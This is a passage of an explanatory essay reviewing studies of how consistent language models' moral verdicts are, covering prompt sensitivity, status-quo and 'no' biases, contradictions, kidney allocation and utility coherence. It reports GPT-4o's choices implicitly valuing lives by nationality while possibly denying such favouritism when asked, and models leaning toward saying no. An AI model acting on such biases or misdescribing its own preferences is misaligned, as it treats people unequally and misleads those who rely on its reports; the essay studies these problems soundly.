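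Much of the 24.3 per cent probably has little to do with the narrator. The other point-of-view version kept the posters' original first-person narration, but removed the forum's slang and ended with a question such as "Am I at fault?" It still flipped 21.3 per cent of verdicts, against 27.3 per cent for the third-person version.

The instructions had also changed, though. The prompt for the original posts named the forum and asked whether the poster was "the asshole", while the prompt for the first-person rewrites presented an "ethical dilemma" and offered labels such as "At_Fault". These questions differ, because someone can be at fault for an honest mistake without being an asshole. Even meaningless changes of label can affect the answer. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that models' responses were highly sensitive to changes as simple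 as replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)". The six-point gap between the two versions is therefore a better guide to the effect of the narrator than the full 24.3 per cent, but it is still rough, because the prompts for the two versions also differed.

### Changing only the instructions

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also tested changes to the instructions. Their standard prompt asked for a verdict and then an explanation. One variant reversed that order, and another moved the instructions into the system prompt, a standing message from the developer to the chatbot that users normally don't see. On 100 unaltered posts, each variant changed between 22 and 23 per cent of the verdicts. On a larger sample of 1,200 posts, most of them altered versions, the researchers reported only 67.6 per cent agreement between the formats. Their breakdown by model gives slightly higher figures, with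 average agreement between pairs of formats ranging from 71 to 78 per cent.

GPT-4.1 was the most repeatable of the four models, but moving the instructions changed 39 per cent of its verdicts. A developer who checked it only by asking the same question several times would have thought it much more stable than it was.

The researchers conclude that the way of asking matters more than any other factor they tested. The comparison is not quite fair, because they chose the posts for this test so that the four main verdicts were equally common. In the full collection, more than half of the verdicts blamed the other party alone, and those were the least likely to flip. The smaller sample therefore has a larger share of borderline quarrels, where verdicts would flip more often after any change, or even if the same question were simply repeated. But this noise is unlikely to explain the result for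 GPT-4.1, since it would have to be ten times as common on these posts as it was overall.

In a final variant, the models received only the post, with no instructions. They often responded with sympathy and practical advice, and another language model sorted the responses into verdicts. More than half of these verdicts differed from those under the standard prompt, but this figure is unreliable because the sorting model agreed with human raters on only about half of a small sample when choosing among five categories. The share of verdicts blaming the poster alone fell from 38.2 per cent to 9.2 per cent. This finding is more credible because the sorting model was much better at telling whether a response blamed the poster at all. People who confide in a chatbot seldom ask it to choose from a list of verdicts, so they may get a gentler judgement than tests using such a list suggest.

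### Newer models and thinking modes

Many chatbots can now write out their reasoning before they answer, but in the Reddit study this hardly made their verdicts more consistent across different wordings. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict under all three sets of instructions for 69.2 per cent of posts when it reasoned first and 67.8 per cent when it didn't. DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, did so for 61.3 per cent, compared with 58.6 per cent for V3.

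*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B. Each model judged 100 scenarios three times in "instant" mode and three times in "thinking" mode. Each model had the same parameters in both modes, so a difference in its verdicts between modes could not come from comparing a stronger model with a weaker one.

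Ten of the cases came in two wordings with the same meaning. Every model gave matching verdicts on at least nine of the ten pairs, in both modes. Across all models and modes, there were six mismatches in 100 comparisons. Madur had expected rewording to change more verdicts and notes that earlier research suggested it would. That research studied models that did not reason before answering, including those whose moral preferences Scherrer and colleagues surveyed in 2023.

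Ten pairs are too few to establish that the problem has gone. A model that flipped on 20 per cent of all rewordings would still give matching verdicts on at least nine of the ten pairs about 38 per cent of the time. All five models faced the same ten pairs, so testing more models doesn't make up for the small number of cases. Madur wrote the scenarios without independent checking, and many of the others in the set are famous examples, such as the runaway trolley, that were almost certainly in the models' training data. The models also chose their headline verdict from two options, whereas Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's models had five, which gave them more ways to change their verdict.

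Switching on thinking changed the majority verdict on 1 per cent of scenarios for Claude and Gemini, 6 per cent for GPT-5.5, 8 per cent for DeepSeek and 9 per cent for Qwen. Some of these changes may be noise, because verdicts varied between identical runs on up to 7 of the 100 scenarios, depending on the model and mode. The amount of thinking also differed greatly between models, with Claude's reasoning averaging 33 tokens (words or parts of words) and Qwen's 2,639.

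Thinking helped most clearly on ten cases that Madur wrote in three versions each, changing details such as a person's nationality or religion. In instant mode, DeepSeek gave conflicting verdicts on three of the ten, and GPT-5.5 and Qwen on two each. With thinking on, all three models had only one conflict each. Claude and Gemini each had one conflict in both modes. The improvement is encouraging, but it amounts to four fewer conflicts across three models.

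### Leaning towards "no" and the status quo

Random variation flips verdicts in both directions, so it largely cancels out when testers average over many questions. If one way of asking consistently produces more approval than another, the difference must have some other cause.

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) looked for patterns of this kind in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* and compared the models with people. An earlier version, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, describes a first study with 22 dilemmas and a representative sample of 285 Americans. They found, among other patterns, a preference for the word "no".

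Suppose your roommate has a serious problem while you are on an important call. You could ask a model "Should I leave the call to help?" or "Should I stay on the call?" If it answers yes to each question 40 per cent of the time and no otherwise, its answers favour leaving 40 per cent of the time with the first wording and 60 per cent with the second. The 20-point gap comes entirely from the wording.

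404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports an average gap of 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 for the four models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5). Some questions asked whether a person was wrong to do something, or wrong not to do it. Since many acts are optional, "no" can be the correct answer to both. But people answering such questions showed only a small gap, so this is unlikely to explain most of the models' larger one.

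The models also showed a stronger omission bias than people, meaning a tendency to prefer harm that results from doing nothing over harm caused by acting. For example, when a dilemma pitted self-interest against helping others, people chose to help about half the time, whether or not helping required action. The models also chose to help about half the time when it required action, but 99.25 per cent of the time when it meant carrying on as before.

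This second pattern involves more than wording, because whether someone has to act is a fact about the situation, and some philosophers think it matters morally. PsyPost reports that the models leaned towards inaction more than people did even when acting would break no moral rule, so a special respect for rules can't be the whole explanation. It is also hard to see why helping others should be an even choice when it takes effort but almost compulsory when it doesn't.

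Newer models have a similar preference for existing policies. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes an experiment by Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović of the University of Waterloo. In one pair of prompts, a political staffer asks whether wind turbines should pause during bird migration, which would reduce their emissions savings by 1 per cent. The chatbot advises against the pause. When the pause is already policy and the staffer asks about repealing it, the same chatbot recommends keeping it.

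The researchers wrote 24 policy scenarios and varied the size of the trade-off from 1 to 100 per cent. They presented each scenario to six chatbots, both as a new plan and as an existing one, and collected 28,800 responses. The chatbots recommended going ahead about 70 per cent of the time when the policy already existed and about 34 per cent when it was new. ScholarPeer also reports that the odds of a favourable answer were 7.5 times higher for existing policies, which is another measure of the same preference. The two averages alone give an odds ratio of about 4.5, so the higher figure presumably comes from a statistical model that accounts for differences between scenarios. Very little of the variation came from differences between the chatbots.

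A preference for existing policies can be sensible, because repealing a policy has costs, people may have made plans around it, and its adoption is weak evidence in its favour. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues more generally that such biases often serve people well, so anyone who wants to remove them from a model must first decide which are worth keeping. However, nothing in the turbine prompts suggested that repeal would be costly, and the overall gap is 36 points. The tendency also appears outside moral questions. In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023), five models divided a budget between highways and car safety, and all of them favoured whichever split the prompt described as current.

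### Which problems have shrunk?

Minor rewording now seems to change few verdicts. Surface edits flipped 7.5 per cent of verdicts in the Reddit study, and the newer models in Madur's test gave matching answers to nearly all reworded pairs. Delphi's different verdicts on torturing a cat would be surprising from a current model. This is probably a real improvement, but its size is unknown because the studies used different cases and verdict options.

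There is less reason to think that models have stopped responding to the form of the question. The worst results for changed instructions come from models released in 2024 and early 2025. Newer models may do better, but reasoning before answering did little to help those models. The figures on the preference for "no" also come from older models. The preference for existing policies is the best-documented problem in recent models. ScholarPeer reports that Wynes and his colleagues also found it in two models from 2026.

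## Do verdicts on related cases fit together?

A model that gives the same verdict however a case is worded may still judge different cases in ways that don't fit together. Its verdicts may contradict each other. It may also react to an irrelevant difference between cases, as Delphi did with the awesome giraffe, or overlook a relevant one. Overlooking a relevant difference isn't strictly inconsistent, but it suggests that the verdicts don't depend on the right facts.

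### Deriving a contradiction

Logicians write O(a) for "a is obligatory" and P(a) for "a is permissible". An act is permissible exactly when there is no obligation to refrain from it, so P(a) means the same as "not O(not a)". An obligatory act is part of every course of action that someone could take without doing wrong, and a permissible act is part of at least one.

Suppose a library manager has limited money and can either divide it equally among all branches (E) or concentrate it on the busiest ones (B). A model judges on one occasion that equal distribution is obligatory, and on another that favouring the busy branches is permissible. The contradiction follows in six lines:

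1. O(E). Equal distribution is obligatory (one verdict).
2. P(B). Favouring the busy branches is permissible (the other verdict).
3. If B, then not E. The budget doesn't allow both.
4. If E, then not B. This follows from line 3.
5. O(not B). This follows from lines 1 and 4, because if an act is obligatory, so is whatever it necessarily involves.
6. Not O(not B). This is line 2 rewritten using the definition of "permissible".

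Lines 5 and 6 cannot both be true. The rule used in line 5 has odd results elsewhere (it implies that if you ought to post a letter, you ought to post it or burn it), but it seems harmless here. If every acceptable course of action includes equal distribution, none can include a policy that rules it out.

The derivation depends on line 3, which is a fact about the budget rather than a moral judgement. It also depends on the word "obligatory" in line 1. If equal distribution were only permissible, nothing would follow about the busy branches, because two options can both be permissible even if choosing one rules out the other.

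### Translating chatbots' answers into logic

The library example comes from Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, who looked for contradictions of this kind in language models' answers. They wrote four scenarios. In one, a woman with late-stage dementia keeps asking for her dead husband, and her child tells her he is at the grocery store. The others concern the library budget, a hospital director who funds palliative care for ten dying children instead of a screening clinic that would save 50 adults a year, and a remorseful employee who must be dismissed under company policy.

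Each prompt gave a scenario, then a sentence reflecting one of three schools of moral thought, then the question "Is this morally correct?" Deontology judges acts by rules and duties, utilitarianism by how much well-being they produce, and virtue ethics by the character they express. Each school's sentence had three versions, which made 36 prompts across all the scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, all fairly small models, answered each prompt once.

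Human annotators and software based on Google's Gemini translated the answers into logical statements. The researchers then compared, in pairs, the three answers that a model gave for the same scenario and school, and recorded which pairs conflicted. Each figure in the table is a total for the three models, out of nine pairs.

| Scenario | Deontology | Utilitarianism | Virtue ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
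| Lying to a mother with dementia | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Library budget | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Children's care or screening clinic | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Remorseful employee | 0 | 3 | 1 |

Nokhiz and colleagues emphasise that contradiction rates reached 78 per cent. That figure comes from the top left of the table, where seven of nine pairs conflicted. Overall, 19 of 108 pairs conflicted, or about 18 per cent.

Some of these conflicts are doubtful. In the library case, the translation treats equal distribution as obligatory, but Llama's answer only described spending on smaller rural branches as "morally justifiable" and "morally correct". That makes it permissible, so the answer doesn't support line 1 of the derivation. Llama's other answer leans the same way, since it recommended meeting the needs of every branch after noting that favouring the busy ones could be considered justifiable from a utilitarian perspective.

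One of the conflicts about the dementia case is weaker still. Llama wrote in one answer that the morality of the lie depends on motivations and consequences, and in another that it depends on weighing honesty against the need to protect the mother. The researchers translated "depends on" as "if and only if" and counted the answers as a conflict because the two conditions differ. But both statements would be true if, for example, both conditions held.

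The prompts also changed more than the wording, although Nokhiz and colleagues describe the three versions as differing only in surface phrasing. According to one library prompt, rural users have no alternatives and would gain more than city users, while according to another, equal funding would overwhelm the busy branches and reduce total library use. A utilitarian should respond differently to these prompts because the predicted consequences differ. According to one dementia prompt, only the lie maximises happiness, while according to another, the mother might discover it and suffer far more. The prompts about duty added fewer facts, but they emphasised different duties, and in some the question was about telling the truth instead of lying.

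Other conflicts are harder to explain away. GPT-OSS's answer to one prompt was that keeping the employee could be morally correct, given proper safeguards. Its answer to another was to dismiss the employee, on the grounds that even a compassionate exception would undermine trust. One prompt mentioned the family's financial ruin and the other a possible breakdown in discipline, but a careful judge could have foreseen both effects from the scenario and would have weighed both each time.

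The study also missed at least one apparent contradiction, because it compared answers only within a school. After a prompt about duty, GPT-OSS answered that it was "morally questionable" to put strict truth-telling above the mother's well-being. After a prompt about well-being, it answered that telling her the truth was "morally preferable". Both prompts described the truth as harmful to her. But GPT-OSS answered each prompt only once, and it might have given conflicting answers to the same prompt if asked twice. The study gives good reason to think that small models sometimes give contradictory answers, but 18 per cent is not a reliable estimate of how often they do.

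### Principles and verdicts in Delphi

Delphi's verdicts were short and needed less translation. In *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022) gave Delphi adapted versions of questionnaires psychologists use to measure people's moral outlook. They wanted to know whether a model trained on individual cases had learned general principles.

Delphi's verdicts fit together to some extent. It agreed with every item implying that all people's welfare counts equally, and with none implying that one may harm someone for the greater good. Its answers resembled the views of young, educated, liberal Westerners, the sort of people who had supplied most of its labels.

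Delphi's verdicts on cases did not always fit these principles. Fraser and colleagues expected Delphi to reject pulling a switch to divert a runaway trolley from five workers to one, but it answered "It's ok". It rejected pushing a large man off a bridge to stop the trolley, and sacrificing one person to help others in eight further dilemmas. These verdicts could still be coherent. Many people judge the switch and bridge cases differently, and some philosophers defend this distinction by arguing that only the man on the bridge is used as a means. A principle of that kind would fit most of Delphi's verdicts, although Fraser and colleagues suggest that Delphi may just have reacted to the more violent wording of "push him".

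Delphi's verdicts on tradition contradicted each other more clearly. It rejected the statement that an act can never be wrong if it conforms to society's traditions, and also the statement that such an act may be wrong. Each statement is the negation of the other, so one of them must be true.

Delphi also labelled torturing an innocent person to stop a bomb as wrong, but put refraining from the torture in its "discretionary" class. Taken strictly, these verdicts conflict, because refraining is obligatory if the torture is wrong, and a discretionary act is optional. However, the second verdict came with the phrase "It's expected", so the problem may be that the class covers both optional acts and unremarkable ones.

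### When a few letters change the facts

The rewording tests in the previous section changed the words of a case but were meant to keep the facts the same. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* reports a test that kept most of the words and changed the facts. A model that responds to familiar phrases more than to their meaning could do well on the rewording tests and badly on this one.

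They took 30 of the moral scenarios on which GPT-3.5 had agreed so closely with people, and changed a few words or letters in each. The 374 Americans who passed an attention check rated either the original or the altered versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Four models rated both versions.

In one scenario, a person always pays off their debts before buying things for themselves. People gave this an average rating of 2.56. When the person paid off debts before buying food for their children, the rating fell to −0.32. GPT-4o-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2024, gave the original 3.70 and the altered version 3.81. It therefore rated the parent who puts creditors before the children's food slightly higher. Here are some other examples:

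| Original | Altered version | People's ratings | GPT-4o-mini's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him | To shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Campaigning to free wrongfully convicted prisoners | Rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Taking a shortcut on a marathon course to win | Running on the course to win | −2.51 → 1.22 | −3.80 → −3.90 |
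| Setting traps to kill stray cats | To kill rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |

Altering the 30 scenarios changed people's ratings by an average of 2.20 points, compared with 0.42 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 1.18 for Llama-3.1-70B and 1.25 for CENTAUR. CENTAUR is a version of that Llama model trained on about 10 million human responses from psychological experiments. The models' ratings had correlations of at least 0.97 with people's on the original scenarios, but only 0.46 to 0.64 on the altered ones. The close agreement on the original scenarios therefore seems to have depended partly on their familiarity.

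Some of the altered scenarios are bizarre. In one, which GPT-4o-mini rated −3.28, someone closes a lift door before "an elderly mosquito" can get in. The instructions told both people and models that odd words were not mistakes, so it would not be reasonable for a model to treat such a sentence as a typing error. People's ratings are not a perfect standard either. They gave a positive rating, 1.76, to helping a man in a wheelchair "into a busy intersection", presumably because many of them misread "into" as "across".

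The researchers also designed the changes to expose this weakness, so the averages don't show how often it affects ordinary questions. Newer models may well detect more of the changes. But the marathon verdict is hard to defend, because the model judged it wrong for an entrant to run the race.

### Choosing who gets a kidney

A model can notice every relevant fact and still combine them badly. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) tested this by asking nine models (the newest was Gemini 2.5 Pro) which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. They compared the answers with people's choices in earlier studies.

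When patients differed only in age or drinking habits, the models' choices generally matched those of most people, who favoured younger patients and lighter drinkers. The match was weaker when patients differed in their number of dependants. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, chose patients with fewer dependants, while most people chose those with more. It isn't obvious that most people are right, because giving priority to parents disadvantages patients who have no children.

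In another experiment, people and language models chose between two patients. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one drink a month or five a day, and was either healthy or in remission from skin cancer. These features make eight kinds of patient and 28 possible pairs. People usually gave more weight to age than to drinking, but might choose the older patient if the younger one both drank heavily and was in remission. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient. Llama-3.3-70B always chose the lighter drinker.

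Suppose a patient gets 3 points for being young, 2 for drinking little and 2 for good health (these numbers are invented). A young heavy drinker who has had cancer scores 3, and an old, healthy light drinker scores 4, so the older patient gets the kidney. Under a strict priority for age, the younger patient would get it whatever the other facts were. Philosophers call such a priority lexical because it works like alphabetical order, in which the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same.

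The DeepSeek models' choices look like a lexical priority, but they could also come from ordinary weighing with a very large weight on age. If being young were worth 5 points, the younger patient would win every comparison in the experiment, because the other two features together are worth only 4. Pairs with a small age gap, such as a healthy patient of 31 and a seriously ill one of 30, would help distinguish the two explanations.

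The verdicts don't contradict each other. A rule of always choosing the younger patient is easy to apply consistently, but it ignores other facts that most people think should sometimes decide the matter.

The models were also much more decisive than people. In the test with age, drinking and dependants, 17.3 per cent of people's choices went against the majority, while the figure for the models ranged from 0.2 to 6.2 per cent. This difference alone is not a fault in the models, because the human figure mostly reflects disagreement between people, and a single judge who always gives the same answer has repeat stability.

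Adding an option to flip a coin tested indecision better. People chose it fairly often in all the scenarios, but the models rarely did. The models remained decisive when offered options such as "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" instead of the coin. If two patients have equally strong claims, flipping a coin gives them an equal chance, but a model that always picks the same one does not.

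People may choose the coin even if they don't judge the claims to be equal. Hosseini, who led the study, suggests in *Who gets the kidney?*, a Penn State news article (Fetzer, 2026), that people may not want to accept agency over the outcome. People also sometimes change their choices when they face the same kidney dilemma again.

Further training made the models more like people, within limits. Dickerson and colleagues trained four smaller models on 3,960 choices by 132 people and tested them on other choices by the same people. The best model, Qwen-3-14B, improved from 58 to 77 per cent accuracy, which made it about as accurate as a simple decision tree fitted to the same data. When the data included coin flips, the models began to flip coins too, but more than 60 per cent of their flips were in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed over 75 per cent of the cases where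 the person had flipped.

### Do larger models have more coherent preferences?

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) provides the most optimistic evidence about coherence. The researchers studied 23 language models using 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a pet parrot". In each prompt, they gave a model two events and asked which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked each question several times and with the events in both orders, then averaged the results.

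Researchers looked for cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. No ranking can contain all three preferences. If a model chose at random, a quarter of all triples would form cycles, because two of the eight possible sets of answers are cyclic. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of triples did.

They also tested whether numerical values, called utilities, could account for the choices. In their model each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ², and the probability of choosing x over y is

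P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the gap between two utilities into a probability. If x has an average utility of 2, y has 1, and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time. Such utilities predicted the choices of larger models more accurately than those of smaller ones.

These results don't conflict with the kidney study, because a crude rule can make preferences look very orderly. A model that always favours the younger patient never produces a cycle between patients of different ages. The rule need not concern values, since a model that always picked the shorter description would also have no cycles, as long as no two descriptions were the same length. This is a weakness of forced choices. A model with no real preference must still pick something, and whatever it uses to pick may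 look like a value.

Averaging over the two orders creates a different problem, because the averaged preferences can be more coherent than the individual answers. For example, a model that always picks the first option will choose x half the time and y half the time. The method will record it as indifferent, although its answer reverses whenever the order does. The letters "A" and "B" may matter too, since Oh and Demberg found that relabelling the options this way could change models' moral responses.

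Mazeika and colleagues partly answer these objections. They report that larger models were more consistent across different framings of the same comparison, so averaging probably hides less in those models. They also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire, and found that the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time. A habit of picking the first or the shorter option would not produce that result. Larger models therefore seem to have more orderly preferences, though how orderly depends on how they are asked.

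Orderly preferences can still be unfair. According to Mazeika and colleagues, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They calculated this by fitting a curve to the utility of saving N lives in each country:

U(N) = a ln N + b

The exchange rate is the ratio of lives at which two countries' curves give equal utility. If both curves have the same a, the exchange rate is 10 when their values of b differ by 2.3a, and 100 when they differ by 4.6a. Modest errors in the estimated utilities can therefore produce large errors in the rate. This makes the figure of 10 less reliable than the claim that GPT-4o's choices favoured some nationalities.

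A ranking of lives by nationality could be free of cycles and still fail to treat like cases alike, because a person's nationality doesn't make their life worth more. The ranking may also conflict with the model's stated principles. Mazeika and colleagues note that GPT-4o may answer no when asked directly whether it favours one country's people over another's. A test that used only pairwise choices would miss this contradiction.

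## Why do systems trained on many people's judgements contradict themselves?

People contradict themselves, and a model can learn contradictory verdicts from them. But a model could end up with contradictory verdicts even if everyone it learned from was perfectly consistent. Some contradictions can arise when researchers combine different people's judgements, and others can come from the way a model learns or from what its users leave out.

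### How consistent people form an inconsistent majority

According to *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a paper on how people label data, it is standard practice for researchers to keep the majority's answer when annotators disagree about a label. But if researchers take the majority's answer to each question separately, the answers may be inconsistent as a set.

Suppose Anna promised to help a friend move house and didn't turn up. Ben, Carla and Dev each judge whether the promise was binding, whether anything excused breaking it, and whether she acted wrongly. They all agree that she acted wrongly if and only if the promise was binding and nothing excused breaking it.

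| | The promise was binding | Nothing excused breaking it | She acted wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Carla | Yes | No | No |
| Dev | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each person's answers are consistent. Carla thinks Anna had a good excuse, and Dev thinks she never made a binding promise. But according to the majority, the promise was binding, nothing excused breaking it, and Anna did nothing wrong. Only Ben is in the majority on both of the first two points.

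Legal scholars noticed this problem in courts with several judges. The philosophers List and Pettit call the general problem the discursive dilemma in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002). In one of their examples, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to fund a safety measure. Majorities think that the danger is serious, that the measure would work, and that the loss of pay is bearable. But each employee rejects a different one of these claims, so all three vote against the sacrifice.

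The dilemma needs at least three linked statements. Any two majorities of the same group share at least one member, so if every member is consistent, two contradictory statements can't both have majority support. List (2009), in *The theory of judgment aggregation*, gives the general condition. Majority judgements can be inconsistent whenever the questions include three or more statements that can't all be true, but would be compatible if any one of them were dropped. The dilemma therefore can't explain a contradiction between two verdicts if the same people supplied the labels for both.

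The dilemma isn't especially rare. Four sets of answers about Anna are consistent: the three in the table and "no" to every question. If three people each picked one of these sets at random, they would produce it about 9 per cent of the time (6 of the 64 possible combinations).

### List and Pettit's theorem

List and Pettit proved that the problem isn't limited to majority voting. Their theorem concerns two or more people who judge at least two separate statements, P and Q, along with "P and Q" and its negation. Each person's judgements are complete (they accept every statement or its negation), consistent (they never accept both) and deductively closed (they accept whatever follows from what they already accept). Ideally the group's judgements would meet the same standards, and the method of combining judgements would meet three further conditions:

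- Universal domain: the method works for every possible combination of complete, consistent and deductively closed judgements.
- Anonymity: it gives everyone equal weight, so the result stays the same if two people swap their judgements.
- Systematicity: it treats all statements alike, so the group's judgement on a statement depends only on who accepts that statement, and two statements accepted by the same people get the same result.

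The theorem is that no method can meet all these requirements.

Anna's case shows why. Let P be "the promise was binding" and Q be "nothing excused breaking it". Two people accept P, two accept Q, and two accept "not both P and Q". Together, anonymity and systematicity require the group to treat statements with equal numbers of supporters the same way, so it must accept all three or reject all three. If it accepts them all, it contradicts itself. If it rejects them all, it rejects "not both P and Q", so by completeness it must accept "P and Q". Deductive closure then requires it to accept P, which it has rejected.

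This argument does not depend on majority voting, so it also applies to a rule that requires the support of two-thirds of the group, or of everyone. List describes a stronger, later result that if one drops anonymity and keeps the other requirements, the only methods left are those in which one person's judgements always decide. Every practical method therefore gives up at least one of the requirements, for example by voting on the reasons for a verdict and deriving the verdict from the results.

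The dilemma can affect a model even if nobody holds a vote. The best-fitting model reproduces how its annotators split on each case, so returning its most probable verdict is the same as taking a majority vote on that case.

The theorem doesn't strictly apply to a trained neural network, though, because the network's verdict on one case also depends on the labels of other cases, which violates systematicity. This could be useful, because a network might learn that breaking a binding promise without an excuse is wrong and apply this to Anna even though most annotators said she did nothing wrong, but nothing guarantees that it will.

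The theorem also doesn't show how many contradictions in real systems arise this way. Delphi's training data are little help in finding out, because most of the rules in its largest source had only one rater. To detect the dilemma, researchers would need to know how the same people judged several linked cases.

### Different annotators for linked cases

Even two verdicts can contradict each other if different people supply the labels. The statements "It is okay to eat meat" and "People ought not to eat meat" are negations of each other. Suppose 55 per cent of people accept the first and reject the second, and 45 per cent do the reverse, so everyone is consistent. For each statement, researchers pick three people at random and record the majority's answer. Both statements can then be recorded as accepted, or both as rejected.

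The minority view determines a label if at least two of the three people hold it. The probability of this is

3 × 0.45² × 0.55 + 0.45³ = 0.334 + 0.091 = 0.425

so the less popular view supplies about 43 per cent of the labels. The two statements get labels from opposing views if the minority determines one label and the majority determines the other. The probability of this is

2 × 0.425 × 0.575 = 0.489

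About 49 per cent of such pairs therefore have contradictory labels, with both statements accepted or both rejected. No pair would have contradictory labels if the same three people had labelled both statements.

Voting hardly helps here, since the figure would be 49.5 per cent with a single annotator for each statement. How much people agree matters far more. If 90 per cent of them shared one view, three-person votes would give contradictory labels to only about 5 per cent of pairs.

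A model trained on contradictory labels can still give consistent verdicts. Suppose the data include thousands of statements about eating meat, and 57 per cent of their labels follow the more popular view. A model that treats all these statements as raising the same question will give the popular view a probability of about 0.57 for each one. If it always returns its most probable verdict, it will follow the popular view every time.

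But a probability of 0.57 is close to even, so a small effect of wording could reverse the verdict. The Reddit study by van Nuenen and Sachdeva offers some support for this. They asked four models to judge 200 of the original posts 15 times each and scored how much the verdicts varied, from 0 if they were always the same to 1 if all five options were equally common. They then checked how often altering a post changed the verdict. The predicted rate was between 15 and 25 per cent, depending on the model, for posts with a score of about 0.05, and between 35 and 55 per cent for posts with a score of 0.4.

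Part of this increase is noise. The result also doesn't show why the models were uncertain. Possible reasons include disagreement among the people who wrote the training text and a lack of information in the post.

Researchers can make labels more consistent by choosing annotators who think alike. *The Consensus Trap* criticises common measures of annotator agreement for encouraging this, because removing the people or labels that diverge raises the score. Researchers can also leave out divisive topics, as in the ETHICS dataset. Both practices reduce contradictions in the data but leave the model with little guidance on questions where people disagree.

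### Scoring one case at a time

The usual training loss scores each case separately, so if the labels contradict each other, the model that minimises the loss contradicts itself too.

Suppose both statements about meat have the label "yes". A model that gives each "yes" a probability of 0.9 has a loss of

−log 0.9 − log 0.9 = 0.21

A consistent model would have to give the two answers probabilities that add up to 1, because exactly one of the statements is true. The best it can do is 0.5 for each, which gives a loss of

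−log 0.5 − log 0.5 = 1.39

Training therefore pushes the model towards accepting both statements.

Even when the labels are consistent, ordinary errors can produce contradictions, because a system that scores well on single cases can still make frequent mistakes across a long chain of related questions. Delphi's overall accuracy was 92.8 per cent. If its errors were independent, the probability that three linked verdicts were all correct would be 0.928³, or about 80 per cent. For ten linked verdicts, it would be 0.928¹⁰, or about 47 per cent.

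Real errors are not independent, because a model uses the same parameters for every case. For example, a model that wrongly associated evenings with rudeness might object to drumming, vacuuming and mowing at six o'clock, and so get all three cases wrong. If errors on related cases always occurred together, three verdicts would all be correct 92.8 per cent of the time, as would ten. If no two ever occurred together, the figures would be 78.4 per cent for three verdicts and 28 per cent for ten. The true figures lie within these ranges, but Delphi's overall accuracy doesn't determine where.

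An error also doesn't always produce a contradiction. Suppose the correct answer to all three statements about Anna is "no". A model whose only error is to classify the promise as binding gives the same answers as Carla, which are consistent. If a model made independent errors at Delphi's rate, its three verdicts would contradict each other about 8 per cent of the time. If the correct answers were all "yes", a single error would always produce a contradiction, and the figure would be about 19 per cent. A model that consistently applied a mistaken rule, such as that every broken promise is excusable, would often be wrong about people like Anna without ever contradicting itself.

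The case for blaming the loss rests mostly on this kind of reasoning, and some evidence counts against it. Mazeika and colleagues found that large language models had very few cyclic preferences, though presumably nobody had trained those models specifically to avoid cycles. Models may learn a good deal of consistency from text, since writers usually try not to contradict themselves.

Delphi also had some indirect training in consistency, because its data included reversed versions of many rules, which it was trained to reject. But these examples covered only simple reversals, and Delphi still rejected both a statement about tradition and its negation.

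### Words that go with approval or blame

A model can lower its loss considerably by learning which words tend to appear with which labels. Suppose that 95 of every 100 acts described with the word "kill" have the label "wrong" and the rest have the label "okay". A model that gave each label a probability of 0.5 would have an average loss of 0.69 on these acts. Giving "wrong" a probability of 0.95 whenever the word appeared would reduce the loss to 0.20. To reduce it further, the model would have to learn what distinguishes the exceptions, such as killing time or killing weeds.

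Such a model would judge most of these acts correctly, but it could give different verdicts on two descriptions of the same act if only one contained the word. It might also give the same verdict on two very different acts because their descriptions shared a phrase. GPT-4o-mini did something like this when it condemned shaving an elder almost as strongly as shaming him.

Word associations might also explain Delphi's verdicts on the giraffe. "Awesome" usually expresses approval, and "if I really want to" sounds like permission, as in "it's okay to leave the party early if you really want to". If Delphi had learned these associations, they could have outweighed "stealing". This is plausible, but Delphi's answers alone can't confirm it. One could test it by counting how often these phrases appear with approving labels in the training data, or by adding them to descriptions of many other crimes.

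Delphi did more than react to single words. Jiang and colleagues report that it called hitting the brakes "okay" but hitting the wall "bad", and throwing a metal ball "dangerous" but throwing a meatball "rude", although the last two phrases look similar. It allowed speaking loudly in a library because the building is on fire, but not because you lied to others that it is. This last pair is weaker evidence than the others, because the word "lied" usually goes with blame. The designers also picked these examples to show what Delphi could do.

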